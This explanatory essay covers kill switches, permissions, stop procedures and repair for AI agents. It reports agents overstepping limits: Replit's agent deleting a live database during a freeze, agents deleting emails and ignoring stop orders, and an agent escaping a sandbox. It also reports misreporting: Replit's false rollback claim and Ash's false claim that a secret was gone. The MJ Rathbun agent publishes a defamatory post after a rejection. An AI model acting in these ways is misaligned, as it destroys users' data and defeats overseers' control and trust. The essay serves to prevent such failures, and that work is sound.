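The quickest way to forbid an AI agent from taking an action is to write the ban into its instructions, but the agent may not obey. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using Replit's coding agent to build an app for SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze", meant to stop all changes to the live system. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

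The ban was clear and, by SaaStr's own account, came with eleven separate warnings in capital letters. But the agent had direct access to the live database throughout, because the app used a single database for both development and real data. According to the same account, nobody could have enforced a true freeze on Replit's system at the time. After some database queries came back empty, the agent issued destructive commands, which the database executed.

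When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated the explanation that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can generate plausible but false accounts of its behaviour. Its output also stated that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data himself. Anyone repairing such damage should check the recovery options without relying on the bot.

Wang and colleagues explain that written bans are weak because they reach the model through the same channel as every other instruction. The model produces its next command from all the text in its context, including the ban, the task, earlier messages and the latest error report, so the ban only makes a forbidden command less likely. If the permission has been withdrawn, the database rejects the command when it arrives, whatever text led to it.

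Even a very reliable ban can fail over a long job. Suppose an agent follows a ban 99.9% of the time and faces 1,000 separate occasions on which it might break it. If the occasions are independent, the chance that it breaks the ban at least once is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real occasions are not independent, and an agent that has gone wrong once may be more likely to do so again. The calculation still explains why a ban can work for a week and then fail.

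Replit responded by restricting the agent's access. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now change the development database but can only read a copy of the live one. This would have prevented the July deletion even without any warnings. The company also added a mode in which the agent can plan and chat without changing anything, though SaaStr doubted that this was a true freeze.

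The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it has changed the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, Replit makes the same change to the live database when the user publishes a new version of the app. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so this protection depends on the user reading the warning. Some older apps may still use one database for both development and live data. The read-only copy also does not protect an outside database that the owner has connected to the app with their own password.

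Written bans remain useful for behaviour that permissions cannot control. The forum's staff can tell the bot not to be sarcastic to new members, but they cannot withdraw permission for sarcasm, because the enforcement point treats sarcastic and kind replies as the same action. It also helps to tell an agent when it loses a permission, so that it does not spend time looking for another way to do the job.

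### Which combinations are safe

Mowbray's condition is that disabling groups of actions should not make a bot harmful. The forum bot has five such groups, so its owner can check the condition for all 32 combinations of on and off.

Suppose suspended members can learn how to appeal only from the bot's replies. If the bot starts insulting people and the staff turn off its replies, it will keep suspending members, who can't find out how to appeal. Every setting with suspension on and replies off has this fault. The other three groups can each be on or off, so 2³ = 8 of the 32 settings have the fault and 24 remain.

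To rule out the eight, the enforcement point has to block suspension whenever replies are off. It should do so without changing the staff's own choice for suspension:

suspension allowed = suspension switch on AND reply switch on.

If the staff had already turned suspension off for another reason, it stays off when they restore the replies. A rule that turned both switches on together would bring back a fault that somebody had deliberately contained.

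The rule does not help members whom the bot has already suspended, because they cannot learn how to appeal either. It would be better for the forum's login page to show every suspended member how to appeal, so that they do not have to rely on replies for this information. All 32 settings would then pass this test, and the staff could turn off the insults while the bot continued to suspend spammers.

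Owners who link switches instead of removing dependencies soon lose much of the control the switches gave them. If deleting a post without sending its author the usual private message also counts as harmful, turning off private messages must also turn off deletion, which leaves 18 settings. If the bot should also do nothing else while it cannot read new posts, only 10 remain. Turning off "reading" then stops the whole bot, which a volunteer would not guess from the label.

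The owner of a bot with twenty groups cannot check every setting, but can check pairs by asking whether each group would do harm if one particular other group were off. This takes 20 questions for five groups and 380 for twenty. Checking pairs misses harm that depends on three groups. If the forum bot explained appeals in both replies and private messages, suspension would be harmful only when replies and private messages were both off. Four settings would fail, and the owner would not find them by checking pairs.

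### Ways round a switch

All of this assumes that blocking an action blocks its effect. That assumption is false for the coding agent that can still edit files from a command line, and it can be false for any bot with a tool that accepts free-form requests. *SoMi-ToM* (2025), a test of how well AI models understand social interactions, lists the commands for an agent in a game world. One command stops the agent chatting but lets it continue its current action, another stops everything it is doing, and a third has it generate code for behaviour that no existing command covers. If somebody disabled only the command for walking up to a player, the agent might still reach the player by writing its own code.

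The owner could also disable the general-purpose tool, but a coding agent can do so little without a command line that this nearly halts it. Enforcing the restriction at the resource that needs protection is usually better. If the forum's database rejects every deletion from the bot's account, deletions fail whether the bot uses the deletion tool or a command line. Replit's read-only copy works on this principle.

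An agent that lacks a precise tool may also use a cruder one. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a two-week experiment in February 2026. Six OpenClaw agents ran on isolated virtual machines, with email accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

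A researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a fictional password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Nobody had set up a tool for Ash to delete email. When she kept pressing, Ash looked for alternatives and eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved this, and approved it again when Ash double-checked.

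Ash then wiped its own email setup and lost access to its mail, without achieving the purpose of the request. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website, which the local reset had not affected. He had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

Nobody had disabled email deletion in an emergency here, so the case is only indirect evidence about switches. Ash also made a separate mistake by taking a destructive instruction from someone who was not its owner. But an agent that meets a refusal is in much the same position as one that lacks a tool, because it still has a job to finish and other tools to try. When staff turn off a precise action, they should also turn off any broader action that includes it. On the forum, disabling the deletion of single posts achieves little if the bot can still delete a whole discussion. The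 refusal should also include an instruction to stop and report, since a bot that receives only an error message may try something else.

Shapira and colleagues collected cases to establish that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they happen. In the web version of the paper, they add that they departed from OpenClaw's default settings by giving the agents unrestricted use of the command line and no limits on tools. They also did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. An agent with ordinary restrictions might have been unable to wipe its email setup. The agents could also edit any file in their workspace, so they could have changed a switch stored there.

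Sometimes users can reach the same action in several ways and the owner blocks only some of them. In early January 2026 people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Nolan (2026) reports that researchers had found it producing thousands of such images an hour. On Friday 9 January, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. This cut off most users, but like Cobot's ignore list, it restricted who could use the action without disabling the action itself.

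DW reports that five days later, on Wednesday 14 January, X announced a further limit, using technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis. The measures applied to all users, including those who paid, and X also blocked the generation of some images by location. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) also reports that the change covered all users on X.

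In its statement on editing, X named only "the Grok account", but people can also reach the image tools through Grok's own app and website, where a block on the account may not apply. Even on X, the new limit may not have worked at once. The Washington Times (2026) wrote on 15 January that multiple reports suggested people could still make such edits. An announcement is therefore poor evidence that a block has taken effect. Somebody has to try the blocked action by every available route, preferably from an ordinary user's account.

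Engineers would not have needed to find every entrance if requests from X, the app and the website had all passed through a single enforcement point in front of the image model. The enforcement point would still have had to recognise forbidden edits, which is harder than blocking an action outright. Putting a real person in a bikini and changing the colour of their coat are both image edits, so the enforcement point has to check the content of each request, and it will misclassify some. While engineers build and test such a filter, the owner can turn off all editing of photographs of people. That also blocks harmless edits, but it takes much less time to get right.

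### How well permission controls hold up

Owners now use several kinds of permission control for AI agents, and recent incidents have exposed a weakness in most of them.

| Control | Where it was in use | What it did not stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only access | Replit's agent and the live database, since the July 2025 deletion | Changes to the database's structure, if the user approves them on publishing |
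| A token (a kind of password for programs) issued for one job | A Cursor coding agent with a token for managing internet domains | The token also allowed the agent to delete the live database and its backups |
| Approval by a second person | Amazon's coding agent Kiro, in December 2025 | The agent had inherited an engineer's access and could skip the approval |
| Turning off a whole feature | Figma's Make Design tool, which kept imitating Apple's Weather app | It stopped the imitations, but everyone lost the tool |

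The last three cases come from Wang and colleagues. The Cursor agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Its token was meant for a narrow job, but the hosting company's system gave it much wider powers. Owners therefore have to test what a token can do rather than rely on its name or intended purpose.

Kiro's case is more troubling because Amazon was already supposed to have two people approve any change to the live system. The agent, assigned to fix a bug, deleted and recreated part of the system, and a service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. An agent should have its own account, with fewer permissions than the engineer who set it to work. If they share an account, withdrawing a permission from the agent also withdraws it from the engineer.

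Approval steps have other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues note that the one operation that matters may have no approval step, and that people who approve requests all day may stop reading them. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a request worded like routine administration. No one had to approve the export, and the system logged it only after the data had left. The enforcement point should log a dangerous action before carrying it out and add the result afterwards.

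The same study gives some idea of how often controls are missing from the public record. It drew the 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them by type of failure and by how much the agent did on its own. An incident could count under several types.

| Type of failure | All incidents | Where a person took part in each step | Where the agent took the lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
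| People could see the failure but had no chance to stop it in time | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Permission given for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Total in the study | 695 | 453 | 242 |

The middle row fits the argument for checking actions before they happen, since almost all the failures that left people no time to respond came from agents working on their own. But Wang and colleagues warn against reading the counts as rates, because the databases include only publicly reported incidents. The study also cannot show how many of these incidents a per-action switch would have prevented. Researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without the switch to measure that.

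Standard safety tests for agents do not fill this gap. Wang and colleagues point out that these tests measure the model's behaviour while keeping the user's role and chances to intervene fixed. An agent can score well and still have a token that lets it delete backups.

An owner can test a switch directly, though. A tester turns off deletion on a copy of the system, then gives the agent tasks that call for deleting something and leaves its other tools available. The tester then checks whether the data are still there, because the agent's report may be wrong, as Ash's was. If the data survive 50 varied attempts, the true failure rate is probably below 6% (three divided by the number of attempts, a standard statistical rule), provided the test tasks resemble the real ones. If the agent can still delete data and the owner cannot prevent it, the emergency instructions should be to halt the bot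 instead of turning off deletion.

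## Halting the whole bot and repairing what it did

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, was running an OpenClaw agent with access to her email inbox. She had instructed it to get her approval before acting. It started deleting messages without asking, and carried on while she repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. She had to go to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and end the program there.

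AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during "context compaction". A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary omits a rule, the model no longer has it. An agent that breaks a written ban once may still obey it the next time, but not if the ban has dropped out of the summary.

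The agent probably deleted somewhat more than 200 emails, which is consistent with all three accounts. *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails and gives no number. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, puts the number at hundreds. Wang and colleagues give more than 200 and call the deletions irreversible. Their irreversibility is less certain, because Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in a bin for 30 days, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how the agent bypassed this safeguard.

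### A separate channel for the stop signal

Yue's stop commands reached the agent by the same route as her ordinary requests, and a stop command sent that way can fail in two ways. The harness may queue it until the agent has finished its current series of steps, by which time the damage is done. Or the harness may pass it to the model at once, and the agent will probably stop, but, as with a written ban, nothing forces it to. The published accounts do not establish which happened to Yue.

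Ending the program at the computer worked because the operating system can stop a program regardless of the model's output. Systems in the Unix family, which includes macOS, have two signals for this. Programmers can make a program save its work before closing when it receives the "terminate" signal, but a faulty program may keep running. The "kill" signal ends the program before it can do anything more. Engineers usually send "terminate", wait a few seconds and then send "kill". Docker, a common tool for running programs in isolation, waits ten seconds by default.

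Wang and colleagues found that when people did regain control of an agent, it was generally from outside the conversation. One German man's Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at 2 a.m. while he was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and the music ended only after neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged the speaker.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which came out of an international meeting of AI safety experts in May 2026, recommends a separate channel. One of the ten principles in a companion report on agents is "interruptibility", which means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. Developers should therefore build the controls outside the agent's reasoning. The report also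 cites a case study of OpenClaw by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which recommends running kill switches on a part of the system that the agent cannot alter.

OpenAI has built such a channel for its research, called Control Room. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026) describes how a halt works:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model that is running. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
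2. To end the job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If someone has ended the job, the software refuses the request.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives a limit of 35 seconds from the order to halt until a research job's output stops, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The delay arises because the permission check uses a stored copy of the settings. The forum's enforcement point does the same when it refreshes only once a minute. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

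If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. That rule suits research jobs, which can usually wait.

The 35 seconds also cover only the last stage of the correction time. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop an agent that had reached the internet from a training sandbox. A faster halt shortens an incident like that only if people or monitors also quickly notice the problem and decide to stop the agent.

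### What else has to stop

Refusing an agent any more model output does not end a script that the agent has already started. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people interrupt dangerous systems, warns that stopping an AI system at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. An owner who ends the main program should check for the following:

| What may still be active | Why it survives the halt | How to stop it |
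| --- | --- | --- |
| Child processes, the programs that the bot started | On Unix-type systems they usually keep running after the program that started them ends | End the whole group of processes, or shut down the virtual machine they run on |
| Scheduled jobs | The computer's own timetable starts them | Remove them from the timetable |
| A supervisor, a program that restarts the bot after a crash | It may treat the halt as a crash | Give the order to halt through the supervisor |
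| Copies on other machines | Each copy runs independently | Have every copy check one central setting before it acts |
| Work the bot has handed over | Another system is now carrying it out | Empty that system's queue |
| Credentials, such as passwords and tokens | They work for any program that holds them | Cancel them at the service that issued them |

The supervisor is easy to forget because its automatic restarts are usually helpful. It restarts the forum bot within seconds of a crash, but it may also restart the bot after a volunteer has killed it for deleting harmless posts.

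Cancelling credentials works even against copies nobody remembers. Once staff cancel the forum bot's password and end its open sessions, every copy fails at its next action, including one the owner left on an old server two years ago. However, some tokens stay valid until they expire, because the service checks only their signature and date. A token with an hour left could still work for almost an hour after the owner closes the account.

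Cancelling credentials first can also be a mistake, because a bot halfway through a job may need its access to finish or tidy up. The emergency instructions should therefore give the order of steps. No settled procedure exists. Bengio and colleagues list several problems in retiring agents that still need study, including how to end sub-agents and background tasks and how to revoke credentials.

The owner can test a halt under difficult conditions on a copy of the system. When the tester gives the order to halt, the bot should have a script running, a scheduled job due in five minutes and a second copy on another server. The tester then watches the bot's account from outside for ten minutes. If the account does anything in that time, the halt missed something.

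### Stopping in a safe state

Stopping a bot can also cause harm, just as an escalator can injure its riders by stopping suddenly. A safe state is a condition in which a stopped or restricted bot does no further harm, and identifying one takes some thought. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems in a safe state, but Perez notes that rules of this kind rarely specify what counts as one.

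Machine engineers have dealt with this for much longer. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, all of which have rough equivalents in software.

| Category | What the machine does | Nearest equivalent for a bot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Loses power to its moving parts at once | The kill signal |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop under power, then loses power | The terminate signal, followed by the kill signal after a deadline |
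| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | A pause, with the program still in the computer's memory |

The standard permits only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power can move again. It also requires that releasing the emergency button does not restart the machine, so somebody has to start it separately. A bot's owner can adopt both rules.

The controlled part of a Category 1 stop relies on the control system, which may be the thing that has gone wrong. If a bot's clean-up code shares the fault, the bot could do more damage in its last ten seconds. The deadline limits this damage, and putting the clean-up in a separate program that works from a fixed list also helps.

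A chatbot can usually stop at once, even mid-sentence, without harming anyone. But sudden silence could be dangerous for a person who has been describing thoughts of suicide to it. In that case, the website should display a fixed message with a way to reach a human, and should be able to do so without the bot.

If a trading program just stops, its orders stay on the exchange, where other traders can still accept them. It should instead stop making new orders, cancel the waiting ones and then disconnect, which is a category 1 stop. Many exchanges can also cancel a firm's orders automatically when its connection drops, which works even if the program has crashed.

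Cancelling orders does not undo trades that have already gone through. When Knight Capital stopped its faulty program in 2012, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and in 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, according to the SEC. Those positions could keep losing money even with every program switched off. A routine that closed them automatically would be another trading bot, started in the middle of an emergency, so a person should decide how to close them.

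A walking robot that loses power falls over, perhaps onto someone. Standing still is a category 2 stop, because the robot needs power to keep its balance. In an emergency, it is better to lower the robot to the floor and then cut the power. But if the robot is already striking somebody, it may do more harm in the seconds it takes to sit down than it would by falling. Its designers might therefore provide both a controlled sit-down and an immediate power cut, and teach people when to use each.

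### Slow, pause, isolate, end

Operators who have only an off switch may hesitate to use it when they only suspect a problem. Bengio and colleagues recommend graduated steps, from slowing an agent down to pausing it, isolating it and finally shutting it down.

Slowing the forum bot from 30 deletions a minute to 3 would reduce the number of posts lost in half an hour from 900 to 90. That gives staff time to find out whether anything is wrong, and they lose little if it was a false alarm.

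A pause stops the bot but keeps its memory and current work so it can continue later. When it resumes, it may act on old information. A trading program might use prices from ten minutes ago, and the forum bot might delete a post that its author has since corrected. After a pause, the bot should recheck any earlier decision before carrying it out.

Isolation leaves the bot running but cuts it off from everything it could harm. The owner can feed an isolated forum bot sample posts and see which ones it tries to delete, which is impossible once the program has ended. The last step is to end the bot, and whatever it held in working memory is then lost unless somebody has saved a copy.

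Staff should be able to skip to whichever of these steps the emergency requires. Bengio and colleagues point to an IBM framework with a "containment ladder", in which the severity of the problem determines the response. Knight was losing roughly $10 million a minute. Slowing the program to a tenth of its speed would still have cost $1 million a minute if losses had fallen in proportion, so the right first step was to disconnect it.

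The same report mentions redirecting an agent in the middle of a task, which Claude Code allows. Redirecting is a good way to correct a misunderstanding without losing the work so far. It can't replace a halt, because a new instruction can fail for the same reasons Yue's messages did.

The companion report draws mainly on company and government recommendations, and it does not measure how much a ladder improves on a single switch. Each extra step also takes work to build, label and rehearse. If a bot learns while it runs, frequent interruptions may affect what it learns. For a small forum bot, a speed limit and a halt may be enough.

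### Whether the stop exists and works

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025: twelve chat applications with tools, five agents that operate a web browser, and thirteen platforms on which businesses build agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including one on emergency stops, and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries.

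Of the 30 agents, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. None was found for four others, Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, even though they carry out tasks autonomously. Some business platforms let the owner stop all agents or withdraw a deployment, but not stop a single agent. It was hard to intervene in a task given to Browser Use or Perplexity's Comet, both browser agents, until the agent had finished.

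The Index relies on public documents, and only four developers sent substantive comments. The researchers did not test any of the stop controls. Some agents may therefore have controls that aren't documented, and some documented controls may fail to stop child processes. But a control is almost useless in an emergency if the owner has never heard of it.

Wang and colleagues' 695 incidents show some of what happens when people try to intervene. The two databases they used held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched these by product name, tag and words in the title, which left 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They checked the candidates against news reports and kept the cases in which a deployed agent's dealings with people had caused harm. To test their coding, two of the researchers independently sorted a fifth of the incidents and mostly agreed.

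They also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the rest of those records were similar, the study missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the total. None of the 23 needed a new category, which suggests that the list of failure types is more complete than the list of incidents.

In 81 of the study's incidents, people lacked easy control, and in 60 they had no time to step in. In 42, somebody tried to stop the agent or hand the matter to a human, and the attempt failed. The number of incidents in which the people affected could not undo or properly correct the result was also 42.

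Stops also failed when a person was involved at every step, as in 25 of the 42 cases. Users of the companion chatbot Replika, for example, reported that it continued making sexual advances after they had rejected them. In one of the more autonomous cases, an Australian telecoms company's bot sent technicians out by mistake and kept sending them while staff were trying to stop it. Halting the bot later could not undo the trips technicians had already begun.

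We cannot tell from these figures how often a stop succeeds, because the press is more likely to cover severe harm, consumer products and events in English-speaking countries, and rarely reports on a company that halts its own bot in time. Perez found that in most reported cases of AI harm, nobody stopped the system.

### When there is no time to halt

PocketOS lost its database and backups to a Cursor agent in nine seconds, which makes it the clearest example of a case where a halt would have been useless. Wang and colleagues report that the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, where changes are tested before they go live. If PocketOS had had a halt as fast as OpenAI's and somebody had pressed it the instant the deletion began, a halt that took the full 35 seconds would have taken effect 26 seconds after the deletion finished.

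A token limited to its intended job would have saved the data, and so would a delay. The hosting company could respond to a delete command by taking the database offline at once and erasing it a week later, and anyone at PocketOS could cancel in the meantime. The delay works if

holding period > correction time.

The forum bot needs a holding period of at least three days, because a fault that starts on Friday night may go unnoticed until Monday morning. An hour would probably be enough on an ordinary evening, when the owner takes 30 minutes to respond. The bot must also have no way to shorten the period or empty the bin. Delaying deletion takes up storage and is a poor fit for data that the owner has a duty to erase quickly.

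The last protection is a backup. PocketOS had one, but the same token could delete it. A bot's account should be able to add backups, but only an account that no bot uses should be able to delete them. Even a safe backup lacks any changes made since it was created, so with one backup a night, a failure late in the evening loses most of a day's work. The owner also needs to practise restoring from the backup, because one that nobody has restored may be incomplete.

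Backups can't undo payments, emails or anything else that has left the system, but a delay before sending can leave time to cancel. Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds, which suits a person who spots a mistake as they click. A bot that works unattended would need a hold of minutes or hours.

### What makes an action reversible

Wang and colleagues argue that an action can be reversed only if it preserved whatever the reversal needs. The designer therefore determines what can be undone when deciding what the bot may do, and adding an "undo" button afterwards cannot change that. They describe how Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

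Keeping the old data is not always enough. Another agent removed a member from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system. When its user told it to undo this, it could not put the member back. A saved copy of the list would have let the gym's staff do so, but only until somebody else had taken the place. The removed member had never used the agent and had no way to instruct it.

For most of the forum bot's actions, the programmer can choose a form that is easier to reverse.

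| Action | Hard to reverse | Easier to reverse | What remains lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting a post | Erase the text | Hide the post for 30 days | The replies it would have received |
| Suspending a member | Block the account and discard its old settings | Keep the old settings and set an end date | The days the member was locked out |
| Sending a private message | Send it at once | Hold it for ten minutes | Nothing if staff cancel in time, but a message that someone has read stays read |

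After the message has gone out, the best staff can do is send a correction. Database engineers call this a compensating action. It offsets the first action without erasing it, and it may not fully succeed, since some members will read the accusation of spamming and miss the apology.

To undo many actions at once, the bot needs a record made for the purpose. Bengio and colleagues cite a proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. The enforcement point would save the old value before each action, and whoever reverses the actions would start with the latest. Suppose the bot renamed a discussion from "Boilers" to "Heating" and later to "Off-topic". Undoing the second change and then the first restores "Boilers", but the opposite order leaves the title as "Heating". If a member has changed the title since, the undo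 program should ask a person before changing it, to avoid overwriting the member's work.

The forum's staff stopped the faulty deletions after eight minutes, by which time 240 harmless posts were gone. Restoring last night's backup of the whole forum would bring back the posts written before the backup, but it would erase everything members had written since. If the bot had only hidden the posts, staff could restore just the ones its account hid that evening. They should start from the first wrong deletion, not the first complaint, because half of the 240 posts disappeared in the four minutes before anyone noticed. The owner can first run the repaired spam rule over the hidden posts so that real spam stays hidden.

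Before anyone restarts the bot or repairs what it did, somebody should copy its log, memory and queue, since a restart may overwrite the evidence of what went wrong. Bengio and colleagues say that whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs is responsible for both halting it and reversing its effects. On a forum that uses an outside programmer's bot, this may mean that staff restore the posts while the programmer repairs the rule.

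When the owner restarts the bot, the repair may not have worked. A temporary limit of 3 deletions a minute keeps the damage small. In the eight minutes staff need to notice and react, the bot could then hide 24 posts instead of 240.

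## Making a responsible person reachable

In the forum example, finding the owner took 20 of the 30 minutes, even though the staff knew who the owner was. A member whose posts are vanishing may not know that a bot is deleting them, let alone who runs it. Mowbray's "first defence" gives this member a way to reach a responsible human through the bot itself.

The bot may be the only part of the system that a complainant can see, so it is a natural place to put a way to contact the person responsible. In a MOO, a programmer could give the bot a "complain" command that forwards a message to the programmer's mailbox. But a fault in the bot may break the command, and halting the bot disables it. The programmer's address should also appear somewhere that does not depend on the bot, such as its profile page. With an AI agent, the model may answer a complaint itself without passing it on, so the complaint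 command should send the text straight to a person.

### From web robots to Fedora

People who ran early websites had the same difficulty with web robots, programs that follow links and fetch the pages they find. In *WWW robots should be identified*, a message to a mailing list, Putz (1993) asked anyone running a robot to publish its IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. He wanted to separate robots from people in his server's statistics. He could recognise a robot by its address, but the address didn't identify anyone he could contact.

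In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) asked that robots send their name in the User-Agent field of every request and their owner's email address in the From field. Whoever runs the website then has the address from the first visit. Koster also kept a public list of known robots, which he announced in a message headed *Important*.

In his guideline "Be there", he advised owners not to start a robot and then go on holiday, because nobody else could fix it if it upset people. He suggested that they stay logged in to the machine running it, so that others could reach them with "finger" and "talk", two programs for looking up and chatting with users of other computers. They should suspend the robot when they were away for a few days, such as over a weekend. If someone objected to the robot, the owner should keep it off that person's site and not lecture them about the value of the project.

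Koster gives examples of robots whose owners could and could not be reached. One robot fetched the same sequence of about 100 documents three times in four days, and nobody could look up its user with the finger command. Another, the RBSE-Spider, gave its name, and a finger request to its machine led to a conversation with its programmers. These are one man's anecdotes, so we can't infer from them how often a contact address prevents harm.

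Suspending the robot whenever its owner is away solves the problem of absent programmers, which Mowbray found in the MOOs. The rule is still sensible for a bot with one owner and no urgent work. It doesn't suit a bot that removes spam overnight, because that bot has to run while its owner is away, so the owner needs other people who can respond.

The Fedora project, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, requires anyone running a bot account to create a wiki page that explains what the bot does and how to contact the people responsible for it. The contributor mattdm quotes the decision, which passed by five votes to one, in *please document bot account policy*. Contributors can get help even if the bot's owner never replies, because the policy also tells them to ask the release engineering team to disable a bot that causes immediate problems. The project's steering committee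 handles longer-term problems.

The decision was originally in another ticket, and mattdm complained that finding such policies took "archeology". Fedora then added the rule to its public documentation. mattdm also supported a proposal that bots' usernames end in "bot", which would help people recognise them.

### The contact chain

A complaint can fail at several points between the person who sees the harm and the person who can stop it. For the forum bot, there are five such points.

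| Link | How it can fail | What the contact record needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing the harm | The member thinks a human moderator deleted the post | A notice on each removed post that a bot removed it |
| Identifying the bot | Three bots use the same account | A unique name for each bot, the number of the copy or session, and the time of the action |
| Finding the contact | The page is out of date, or is on a server that has crashed | The same address in two independent places, with the date of the last test |
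| Getting an answer | The owner is asleep | The hours that each contact covers, how soon they normally reply, and whom to try next |
| Reaching someone able to act | The person who answers has no access to the bot | What each contact can switch off, and who can halt the bot if they cannot |

If each of the five links works 90% of the time and failures are independent, a complaint reaches someone who can act on it only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Improving the weakest link helps most. In many current products, the weakest link may be one of the first two. Of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index, 21 had no documented default of disclosing that they are AI, and only 7 had published identifiers.

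In a company, customer support may read the mail while only engineers can stop the bot. This problem is easy to overlook because Koster's robot owners usually received the mail and could stop the robot themselves. A message can also reach the right people without looking urgent, as Knight Capital's 97 e-mails did.

### MJ Rathbun, February 2026

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. According to Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the proposal was clearly AI-generated and answered a request labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the proposal. The project required a human to be involved in new code contributions, and he had written up this task for beginners to learn from.

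The account, under the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its blog. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the post accused Shambaugh by name of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because AI agents were not welcome. It also contained factual errors about him. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

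Shambaugh knew which account had attacked him and recognised it as an OpenClaw agent. He could read its code, blog and public comments, but none of them led him to a person. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. Meanwhile, the agent went on offering code to other projects.

He also published a record of the account's activity on GitHub, building on a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. The agent posted an apology later in the same stretch, but the attack stayed online.

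The owner kept the agent running for six days after the attack and eventually came forward anonymously. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The account then went inactive.

Most of what is known about the owner's side comes from their own statement, which nobody has been able to verify. They described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and they switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything it did. They said they didn't order the attack or read it before it was published, and that they usually sent the agent replies of five to ten words. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that they gave Shambaugh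 a conditional apology, saying they were sorry if the experiment had harmed him.

Shambaugh put his own odds on three explanations:

- 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the owner directing or approving it.
- 20% that the owner directed it, or saw it happening and approved.
- 5% that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI, or produced it by hand in a chat session.

These are the judgements of one person, Shambaugh, who was well informed but was also the victim. The activity record is strong evidence against a human doing all the work, since few people work for 59 hours without sleep. It is much weaker evidence against the second explanation, because the owner could have sent a single instruction at any point. Either way, Shambaugh had no way to reach the person who could stop the agent.

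A published email address might not have saved the full six days. The owner says the agent told them about the negative feedback, and they replied only that it "should act more professional". When it had reported comments on its work before, they had usually told it to respond without asking them. If this is true, the complaint reached the owner, who chose to leave the agent running. Complaining to the agent was unlikely to work either, because its personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down". The first defence works only if the contact is willing to act, so Shambaugh also needed somebody else to turn to in case the owner wasn't.

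### Agent identifiers

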